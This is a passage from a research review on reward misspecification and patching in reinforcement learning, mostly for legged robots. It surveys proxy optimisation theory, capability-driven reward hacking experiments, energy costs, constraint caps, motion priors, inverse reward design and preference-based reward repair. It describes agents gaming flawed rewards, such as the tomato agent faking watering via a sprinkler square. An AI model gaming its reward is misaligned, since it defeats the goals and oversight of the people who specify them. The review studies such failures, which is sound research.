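| Fully optimized | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true total rises and then falls below its starting value. If the process settles, the attributes the proxy omits end at their minimum, because any resources still going to them could be used to raise an attribute the proxy counts.

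That need not leave the person worse off. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, full optimization would end with a true total of 19.7, which is better than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually causes severe loss under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If that attribute can fall without limit, the loss is unlimited.

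Something similar can happen to a robot joint that no reward term covers. Bora explains that if turning the joint brings even a slight benefit that keeps growing with the angle, the best position is at the joint's limit, which is where the humanoid's waist jammed. A policy given control of an extra joint therefore needs a new reward term or a commanded position for that joint, even if the old reward had settled.

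### Why frequent updates can prevent the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy should include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the shared resource, which in the content example are the scarcest ones. Revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, when both are at 1. If the system overshoots and they reach 6 while diversity and well-being drop to 3.7, the person should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being, and the true total will rise again.

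Each proxy is reliable only near the state the person chose it for. Close to that state, any gain in the counted attributes is worth more than the loss in the others. Updating the proxy often keeps the system close enough for this to hold, so the total value to the person rises at every step. The guarantee ends when too many attributes are equally worth increasing, and the person should then switch the system off.

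This is the clearest formal case for continued patching, but it asks a great deal of the person, who must:

- see the current level of every attribute, including those that the proxy omits
- know how much a little more of each would be worth at that moment
- update the proxy before the system has moved far
- be able to change the proxy or switch the system off without interference

The system must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps raise a counted one. Without that assumption, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

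Robot engineers meet some of these conditions. They can stop training whenever they like, and a bad round in a simulator wastes only time. But they often cannot see what the reward omits, such as the wear on Cassie's hardware or the jammed waist that Bora's statistics did not show. The gait can also change greatly during training between two checks, which breaks the requirement that the system change slowly.

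The updates also differ from ordinary patching in that the person in the model replaces one short list of attributes with another, whereas an engineer usually keeps the old penalties and adds to them. The result therefore supports continued supervision more than ever longer reward functions. It also implies that an engineer who stops revising an incomplete reward but keeps optimizing for it may lose what the earlier patches gained.

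### Early experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They held each proxy fixed and trained networks of very different sizes on it. In five of the nine cases, greater capability raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly at some network size.

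One of the sudden changes happened where a side road joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks let the controlled cars merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped those cars on the side road. The more numerous cars on the motorway then kept up their speed, so the average rose, but the stopped cars never arrived. Tests with small networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

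Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. This is evidence that more freedom of action can do harm that doesn't show up in the proxy.

These results show that recurrence can happen, but they are weak evidence about how common it is. None of the nine proxies came from patching. Pan and colleagues built the flaws in deliberately, and four of the proxies still caused no such decline. Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on how the true reward is defined. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true goal as low cost.

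### A repaired reward under longer training

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, came closer to testing a patch. They started from flawed rewards for traffic, pandemic and insulin control, and for a small grid world. Their method repairs a reward in rounds:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the behaviour of a fixed reference policy.
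3. It fits a correction, which a neural network adds to the original reward.

The correction stays near zero where the original reward already agreed with the preferences. Where they disagreed, it mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising the reward for the better one, so it works much like a penalty patch.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them from different random starting points. With the usual amount of training, these policies performed close to the best possible level on all three of the larger tasks. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, traffic control held steady and pandemic control improved, but insulin control eventually got worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

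The insulin result matches the recurrence prediction, since a repaired reward worked until training went further. The other two results are evidence that this doesn't always happen. Three tasks with three runs each are too few to estimate reliably how often it does. The preferences also came from a program that knew the true reward, so the repairs were based on better information than a human engineer would have.

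The method's formal guarantee helps explain why longer training can undo a repair. Under idealized preferences, once further repair no longer changes the policy, the repaired reward and the true reward cannot rank the trained policy and the reference policy in opposite orders. This meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of safety, but only for those two policies. The guarantee does not cover a new policy that emerges from longer training.

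### Fixed rewards on robots

A settled reward can fail when the training algorithm changes. *FastTD3* (2025) describes a reward that earlier work had tuned for PPO, the algorithm behind most of the walking robots described so far. The reward produced a natural gait on a humanoid called the G1 when used with PPO, but with the newer FastTD3 algorithm it produced arm movements so abrupt that the gait was unfit for a real robot. The researchers strengthened the penalties to suit FastTD3. When they trained PPO on the revised reward, the robot learned slowly and walked too slowly to be useful.

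This could be recurrence, if FastTD3 found a higher-scoring behaviour that PPO had missed. It could also be a search failure, if the abrupt gait scored lower than the natural one. Either way, the reward had settled for only one algorithm, which is also what Booth and colleagues found in their much simpler game.

More training does not always expose a flaw. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trained one policy for a simulated ANYmal-D to cross 13 kinds of terrain, including stairs, balance beams and floating islands. The reward stayed the same while the number of simulated robots training in parallel rose to about a million. Success rose with each increase in scale and reached 73% with a method that gives the robot more practice on courses it can complete only some of the time. An older method of choosing courses reached 54% at the same scale.

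The form of the reward probably helped. Its main term rewards success at the task by the end of the episode, and the penalties are small. Optimizing such a reward harder mostly means reaching more goals. But the study measured success, so it would not have revealed a gait that became uglier or harder on the motors as training increased. The study also did not start from a reward that someone had patched until it settled.

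Evidence is mixed on whether a reward must change when the robot does. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used one reward formula for 1,012 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, with one set of settings for each class. A policy that learned from the resulting controllers walked on two real robots it had not trained on, and it limped but kept walking when the researchers restricted one of the quadruped's knees. A reward can therefore work for many similar bodies, but other projects still tailor rewards to the robot. *LocoFormer* (2025) combines shared reward terms with terms for particular bodies, and *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) keeps the weights that engineers had tuned separately for each robot.

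Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which they patched a walking robot's reward until it settled, then held it fixed and counted unwanted behaviours before and after widening the policy space. Van Marum and colleagues came close when they kept Digit's reward and trained the robot on longer pushes, but they could not repeat all their hardware tests on the improved controller. It is therefore plausible that unwanted behaviours would return in walking robots, but there is very little direct evidence for or against this.

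Anyone who runs the missing experiment will need to guard against misleading tests. Bora's first push test seemed to show that a gentle sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the simulated robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push struck every robot at the same point in its stride. When Bora varied the timing, falls while walking rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%. An engineer who saw the first result after a change of terrain might have patched a weakness the robot did not have.

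Continued training can also narrow the range of tasks by accident. When Bora resumed training from a saved policy, the program did not restore the difficulty settings. The top commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1 metre per second and stayed there for 2,000 rounds of training, and the terrain also became easier. Comparing results from before and after such a restart could make the reward look more durable than it is, because the later tasks would be easier.

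## Replacing the list of penalties with something broader

An engineer who expects to keep finding new faults can look for a cost, a limit or a set of examples that covers many of them, instead of penalizing each one separately. Digit's bonus for having one foot on the ground did this on a small scale, because it applied to every gait. Such methods also test the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. If one broad cost removes faults that engineers usually penalize separately, those faults had a common cause, and the list of penalties was long only because each one addressed an effect of that cause. The list may never be complete if a broad method still needs an entry for every fault.

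### Energy as a general cost

Dragging a foot, shaking a joint and stamping all waste energy, so a cost on energy might discourage all three. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested this on the A1, a small four-legged robot. Their reward at each time step was

−20 × |forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20 × target speed

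Power is calculated by multiplying each motor's torque by the speed of its joint and adding up the results for all 12 motors. The last term is a survival bonus equal to what the robot loses by standing still. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, for example, a standing robot loses 18 points and gains 18, so it scores zero. Any gait that keeps close to the target speed without using too much power scores higher.

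Fu and colleagues trained three policies with the same reward weights but different target speeds. Each learned a different gait, although the reward has no term for feet. They compared the policies' energy use per metre in simulation with that of a model-based controller, which follows a foot sequence that engineers fixed in advance.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, model-based controller |
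|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, similar to a gallop | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The real A1 moved its feet in the same order as the simulated one. The energy savings are not very surprising, since the model-based controller does not optimize directly for energy. The more relevant result is that torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size all fell during training, though none had its own term in the reward. Engineers often penalize these five quantities separately, so this is good evidence that several common penalties guard against much the same thing. It does not show that each quantity fell as low as it would have with its own penalty.

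Penalizing energy use can also lead a robot to barely clear the ground with its feet, because lifting them takes energy. Other engineers add a reward for foot clearance. Fu and colleagues instead trained the robot on uneven ground, where it would trip if it dragged its feet. They still had to build in the need to lift the feet, but they did so through the terrain instead of the reward.

A single policy for all speeds was harder to train. When Fu and colleagues chose the target speed at random, the robot learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds even though bouncing uses less energy there. The search seems to have failed, since bouncing should have earned more reward. They got around this by training a policy for each speed and then teaching one network to copy them all.

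### Keeping the energy cost from harming the task

An energy cost with a fixed weight can still make a robot worse at its task. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, trained a simulated Unitree Go1 to run straight ahead as fast as possible. Without an energy term it reached 2.12 metres per second. With a fixed energy weight it reached between 1.37 and 1.64, and none of the eight weights they tried did better than no energy term.

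Their alternative looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do best at the task. The program trains two policies side by side. One pursues only the task reward, and the other maximizes

α × task reward − energy used

If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the program raises α, which makes energy matter less. If the second policy catches up, the program can lower α again. The robot trained this way reached 2.86 metres per second in simulation. On hardware it reached about 2.5 and was still speeding up at the end of the run, while a policy with a fixed weight reached about 1.5.

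The priority given to the task explains why this robot was no slower than the one trained without an energy term, but not why it was faster. Training on speed alone must have missed the fastest possible run, since this robot beat it. The energy term must therefore also have helped the search, perhaps by steering it away from wasteful movements early on.

Mahankali and colleagues also trained a robot to follow commands in several directions, and compared their two-term reward with a standard reward with many hand-designed terms. Performance was similar, and the robot trained with the two-term reward used no more energy, though it did worse on fast turns. Replacing the energy penalty with a small penalty on torque, large actions and joint acceleration worked almost as well. Several general penalties seem to have roughly the same effect on training, as one would expect if the usual faults have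 a common cause.

In the multi-directional task, the simulator also applied rules outside the reward. It ended the episode if any part other than a foot touched something, or if power use passed 800 watts. These rules serve the same purpose as two penalties. The energy term also needed a survival bonus, because without one the robot could have gained by falling. Giving the task strict priority carries a further risk, because a tiny gain in speed then justifies any amount of wasted energy, and the energy term cannot prevent a gait that wears out the legs if that gait is the fastest.

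### The difference between a price and a cap

A penalty weight acts as a price, which the robot will pay if the behaviour earns enough. A cap sets the permitted amount directly:

- price: maximize task reward − w × cost
- cap: maximize task reward, with cost no higher than d

Suppose a robot whose feet slide at speed s earns a task reward of 6s − s². With a penalty of 4 points per unit of speed, the best policy slides at a speed of 1. A heavier robot gains more from sliding and earns 12s − s², so under the same penalty its best policy slides at a speed of 4. A cap of 1 on sliding speed keeps both robots at 1. Raising the heavier robot's penalty to 10 would have the same effect, but the engineer would have to find that number by trial and error. A method that enforces caps in effect finds the penalty automatically.

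Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used caps to train six kinds of four-legged robot and the humanoid Atlas, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward kept only three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions, and eleven caps covered the rest. Some caps limited how often something could happen, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or a shin touching the ground. Others limited an average, such as the speed of a foot while it touched the ground.

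For each cap, the training objective includes the term

log(d − C) ÷ t

where C is the current level of the capped quantity, d is the limit and t is a constant that Kim and colleagues set to 100. The slope of this term works like a price of 1 ÷ [t × (d − C)]. It is close to zero when the robot is well within the limit and grows without bound as the robot approaches it. A cap that the robot already satisfies easily therefore has almost no effect, and the engineer can leave it in place. An untrained robot breaks many of the limits, so the program starts with looser ones, just above the robot's current level, and tightens them as it improves.

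### Nine rounds of penalties against three rounds of caps

To show what this saves, Kim and colleagues recorded both ways of correcting a simulated robot. With only two rewards, for speed and low torque, the robot hit the ground with parts other than its feet, let its feet slip and did not trot.

| Fault | Penalty weights tried, in order | Cap that worked the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with parts other than the feet | 1; 100; 10,000 | 2.5% of steps |
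| Slipping feet | 1; 100; 10,000; 1,000 | Average of 0.1 m/s |
| Feet out of the trotting rhythm | 100; 10,000 | 2.5% mismatch |

The penalties took nine rounds and the caps took three. The final robots were similar, though the capped one was slightly better on speed, slipping and rhythm. The method's inventors ran this demonstration, and it probably overstates the advantage of caps, because an experienced engineer would have started with better weights and adjusted them in smaller steps.

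All three faults were there at the start of the nine rounds, and no new kind of fault appeared. The engineer spent six of the rounds finding the right weight for a penalty they had already added. Someone who saw only the number of rounds could easily have thought the robot kept replacing penalized behaviors with new ones.

The patches interfered with one another. When the contact penalty was raised from 1 to 100, slipping increased from 0.96 to 2.10 metres per second, but it fell to 1.23 at the next weight, so the increase may have been partly chance. Later, the penalty for losing the rhythm raised slipping from 0.09 to 0.12. The cap on rhythm also raised slipping, from 0.05 to 0.09, but the cap on slipping was still in force and the robot stayed below its limit of 0.1. A cap protects an earlier correction from a later one better than a fixed penalty does.

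Caps also transferred better to another robot. Kim and colleagues tuned an ordinary reward with twelve terms for a quadruped called Raibo, then used it on the heavier ANYmal C with only an automatic adjustment for mass. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from the intended posture, because the posture penalty was too small to have much effect on that robot. With caps, it followed commands about as well as Raibo. Caps transferred less well with a different formula for the command reward, where the tracking error rose from 0.367 on Raibo to 0.547 on ANYmal C.

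The weight on torque was the only reward coefficient that changed from robot to robot, but it varied thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.03, even though the program had already adjusted for mass. Several caps also changed with the robot's size. For Atlas, Kim and colleagues used a cap as a patch. They set the permitted hip angles by hand, using online videos of the robot, so that it would not spread its legs too far.

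Caps therefore remove much of the work of choosing weights, but they do not shorten the list. Eleven caps and three rewards make a list about as long as an ordinary reward function, and a fault that nobody has listed is just as easy to miss. A cap on how often something happens also doesn't account for how bad each occurrence is. A robot that rarely struck anything could do so with great force and still stay within a limit of 2.5% of steps.

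Morgenstein gives engineers the opposite advice, to enforce everything softly because hard constraints will hurt them. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues' limits start loose and push back gradually. In their tests, the robot broke some limits when the barrier was ten times as sharp, and stayed well inside them but followed commands less well when it was ten times as gentle.

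### Weights that change during training

A related method keeps the penalties but changes their weights as the robot nears a limit. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, the program continually estimates how far the robot will tilt, allowing for the randomness of its exploration. If tilt is the only penalized quantity, the weights are

penalty weight = (estimated tilt ÷ limit)², up to a maximum of 1

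task weight = 1 − penalty weight

At half the permitted tilt, the task has a weight of 0.75 and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. At the limit, the task weight is zero and training only reduces the tilt. The engineer chooses the limit, in degrees, and never sets a weight.

The researchers tried this on a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped, the Unitree B1, with limits of about 10 degrees on sideways and forward tilt. The robot learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second and broke a limit once in 50,000 steps. With a carefully tuned fixed penalty, it broke a limit three times in 25,000 steps and reached only about 0.3 metres per second. The paper puts the improvement at 50%, although these speeds imply that the robot walked about twice as fast. A robot trained with no penalties was no faster, so staying upright did not slow the robot down. The fixed penalty did slow it, and brought no benefit, at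 least over the 500 episodes of training.

The real robot then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without falling in any of five trials. This is an advantage for learning on hardware because a fixed penalty often acts too late to prevent damage early in training. The robot took short steps and barely lifted its feet on flat ground, which kept it stable while it explored.

This test involved only two penalties, so it is weak evidence about replacing a list of sixteen. The method also assumes that the best behaviour incurs almost no penalties and that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in movement. A simulated one-legged hopper violates both assumptions. With the method, it still hopped 20% farther and used 57% less torque than with the default reward, but the method could not rule out falls.

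### Examples of good motion

Engineers can also show the robot how to move, rather than use energy costs and caps to describe what it should avoid. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) does this with recordings of a German Shepherd. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the recorded movement from the robot's, and the robot earns a "style reward" for making the two hard to tell apart. The engineer adds this to an ordinary reward for the task.

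Escontrela and colleagues compared this with the usual remedy for physically implausible movement, a complex hand-written reward. A few seconds of recorded motion were enough to produce an effective style reward, and the resulting policies worked on a real quadruped without the complex reward. The robot, trained to move like an animal, also used energy efficiently and changed gaits naturally. This complements the result from Fu and colleagues, whose robot learned animal-like gaits when trained to save energy. That two such different sources of information led to similar behaviour makes it more plausible that the many hand-written terms were all approximating one thing.

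Morgenstein describes a similar shift among teams that build humanoids. Hand-designed rewards worked so well on quadrupeds that engineers had a standard recipe for almost any four-legged robot. The same recipe gave humanoids an unsteady gait that people in the field call "Drunken Robot Syndrome". Then Boston Dynamics showed its electric Atlas walking, running and dancing smoothly after training on recorded human movement that engineers had adapted to the robot's body. Other teams increasingly use recordings too. In Morgenstein's view, adding reward terms by hand can also narrow down the behaviour, but supplying a recording is easier.

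Morgenstein also warns that a robot rewarded only for matching a velocity and saving energy will find an unnatural gait that does both. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues. A possible explanation is that a humanoid has arms, a waist and a harder balancing problem, so a wider range of odd gaits may use little energy. Nobody has settled this by running the same energy reward on both kinds of body.

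It is also unclear how much of the improvement in humanoids came from the recordings. Morgenstein attributes smooth movement mostly to system identification, which means measuring the real robot carefully enough to simulate it accurately. A team that adopts recordings and improves its simulator at the same time cannot easily tell which change fixed the stagger.

According to Morgenstein, imitation methods that use discriminators suit varied surroundings because they capture only the general style of the recordings, but they are hard to train and interpret. Methods that learn a compact description of each movement are easier to train and follow the recording more closely, but they generalize less well. Kim and colleagues object to imitation in general because the robot can only produce movements like those in the available recordings. For some robot bodies, such as a dog with six legs, no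 recordings exist.

### Permitting good behaviour instead of banning bad behaviour

Arbital proposes something close to this as a general answer to the nearest unblocked strategy. It recommends that an AI choose from "actively whitelisted strategies" in conservative categories, rather than from every conceivable strategy except the banned ones. The difference matters most when the policy space grows, because new behaviours are permitted by default under a list of bans but not under a list of approved kinds.

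A style reward only partly restricts a robot to approved behaviour. A strange new gait will probably look unlike the recordings and lose style reward, even if nobody foresaw it. But the robot may still adopt the gait if it earns enough task reward to make up for the loss. The discriminator can also misjudge movements unlike any in its training data. Kiemel and Kröger used a stricter method, in which their robot arm could choose only accelerations that kept its joints within their limits. Such strict limits are easy to define for joint speeds but very hard to define for a property like "walks naturally".

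### Inferring what the designer meant

Inverse reward design, the method behind He and Dragan's work on driving, is meant to extract more information from a reward the designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain it with a robot that has to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. The reward has no meaningful value for lava, so a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight in.

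Like the traffic cones in He and Dragan's work, lava was absent from the tests, so the designer's reward gives no evidence about its value. The robot treats many possible values for lava as equally likely and picks the route that does best in the worst case. Suppose crossing a cell of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and going around it loses 4 points. The direct route loses 10 points in the worst case, so the robot goes around.

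Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor signal for each terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava signal, as long as the designer's reward was based directly on those measurements. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to draw its inferences from routes planned on those labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

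This method also tends to favour familiar routes, because its most successful version compared each route with the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. The drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

For a walking robot, the method would address only one of the two predicted problems, recurrence after widening, because it makes the robot cautious about anything the designer never tested. It would do little about immediate substitution. The method assumes that the designer's reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment, so it would treat an unnoticed fault there, like Bora's jammed waist, as something the designer wanted. It also requires planning with many candidate rewards, and for a legged robot each of those plans could mean a separate training run. Its rewards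 have to be weighted sums of features that include everything that matters, which is hard to ensure when the problem is something nobody thought of.

### Repairing a reward from preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also start from the designer's reward, but they ask for more information, in the form of preferences between pairs of behaviours. Their method learns a correction to the reward from these preferences, which is close to Armstrong's suggestion that a system could learn from patches.

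The choice of which behaviours to compare matters as much as the preferences between them. In one task, an agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but the flawed reward counts tomatoes as watered whenever they look watered. The agent can make them all look watered by stepping onto a sprinkler square. The method compares this behaviour with that of a reference policy that actually waters some of the tomatoes. The preference for the second behaviour trains the network to assign less reward to the sprinkler square.

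Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others, including one that learned a reward from scratch using only preferences and one that corrected the flawed reward without a reference policy. After two updates, their method did much better than all the others on three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the fourth, traffic control. The method without a reference policy often failed even with many preferences, because a robot that follows a badly flawed reward rarely does anything good enough to learn from. Their method did at least as well as its competitors even when the reference policy was randomly initialized.

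Without the rules that keep the correction small, the network raised the reward for the reference policy's mistakes, and the results became less stable and worse overall.

These results suggest that a system can sometimes learn a general correction from a few rounds of examples, despite doubts raised on Arbital. They do not settle the question, because the simulated preferences came from a known formula, so the network had a definite target, and there may be no such target for human values. The tests also did not include a legged robot.

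### How much each method must be told

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost (Fu and colleagues) | A target speed, an energy weight, a survival bonus and suitable terrain | Faults that use little energy |
| Task first, then energy (Mahankali and colleagues) | A task reward, an energy formula, a survival bonus and rules for ending an episode | Faults that improve the task score even slightly |
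| Caps (Kim and colleagues) | Three reward terms and eleven limits | Anything without a limit, and rare but severe events |
| Adaptive weights (*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*) | A task reward and a limit for each penalty | Anything without a limit |
| Style reward (Escontrela and colleagues) | A task reward and a few seconds of recorded motion | Faults that pay for their loss of style, or that look like the recordings |
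| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | A draft reward, the test environments and a set of possible rewards | Faults already present in those environments |
| Preference repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | A draft reward, a reference policy and many preferences | Faults the judge cannot see, and behaviour that appears only with more training |

The energy cost and the style reward come closest to passing the test described at the start, because each replaced much of a long list of penalties on a quadruped. Caps and adaptive weights reduce the number of rounds of patching per fault, but an engineer still has to name every fault.

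A specification's length is a poor guide to how much information it contains. A few seconds of a dog's movement hold the position of every joint at every moment, far more than sixteen penalty terms could express. The energy penalty, by contrast, is short because the robot's body and the simulated ground already contain much of the information about how to move. It works only if the gait that uses the least energy for that body on that ground is also one that people find acceptable.
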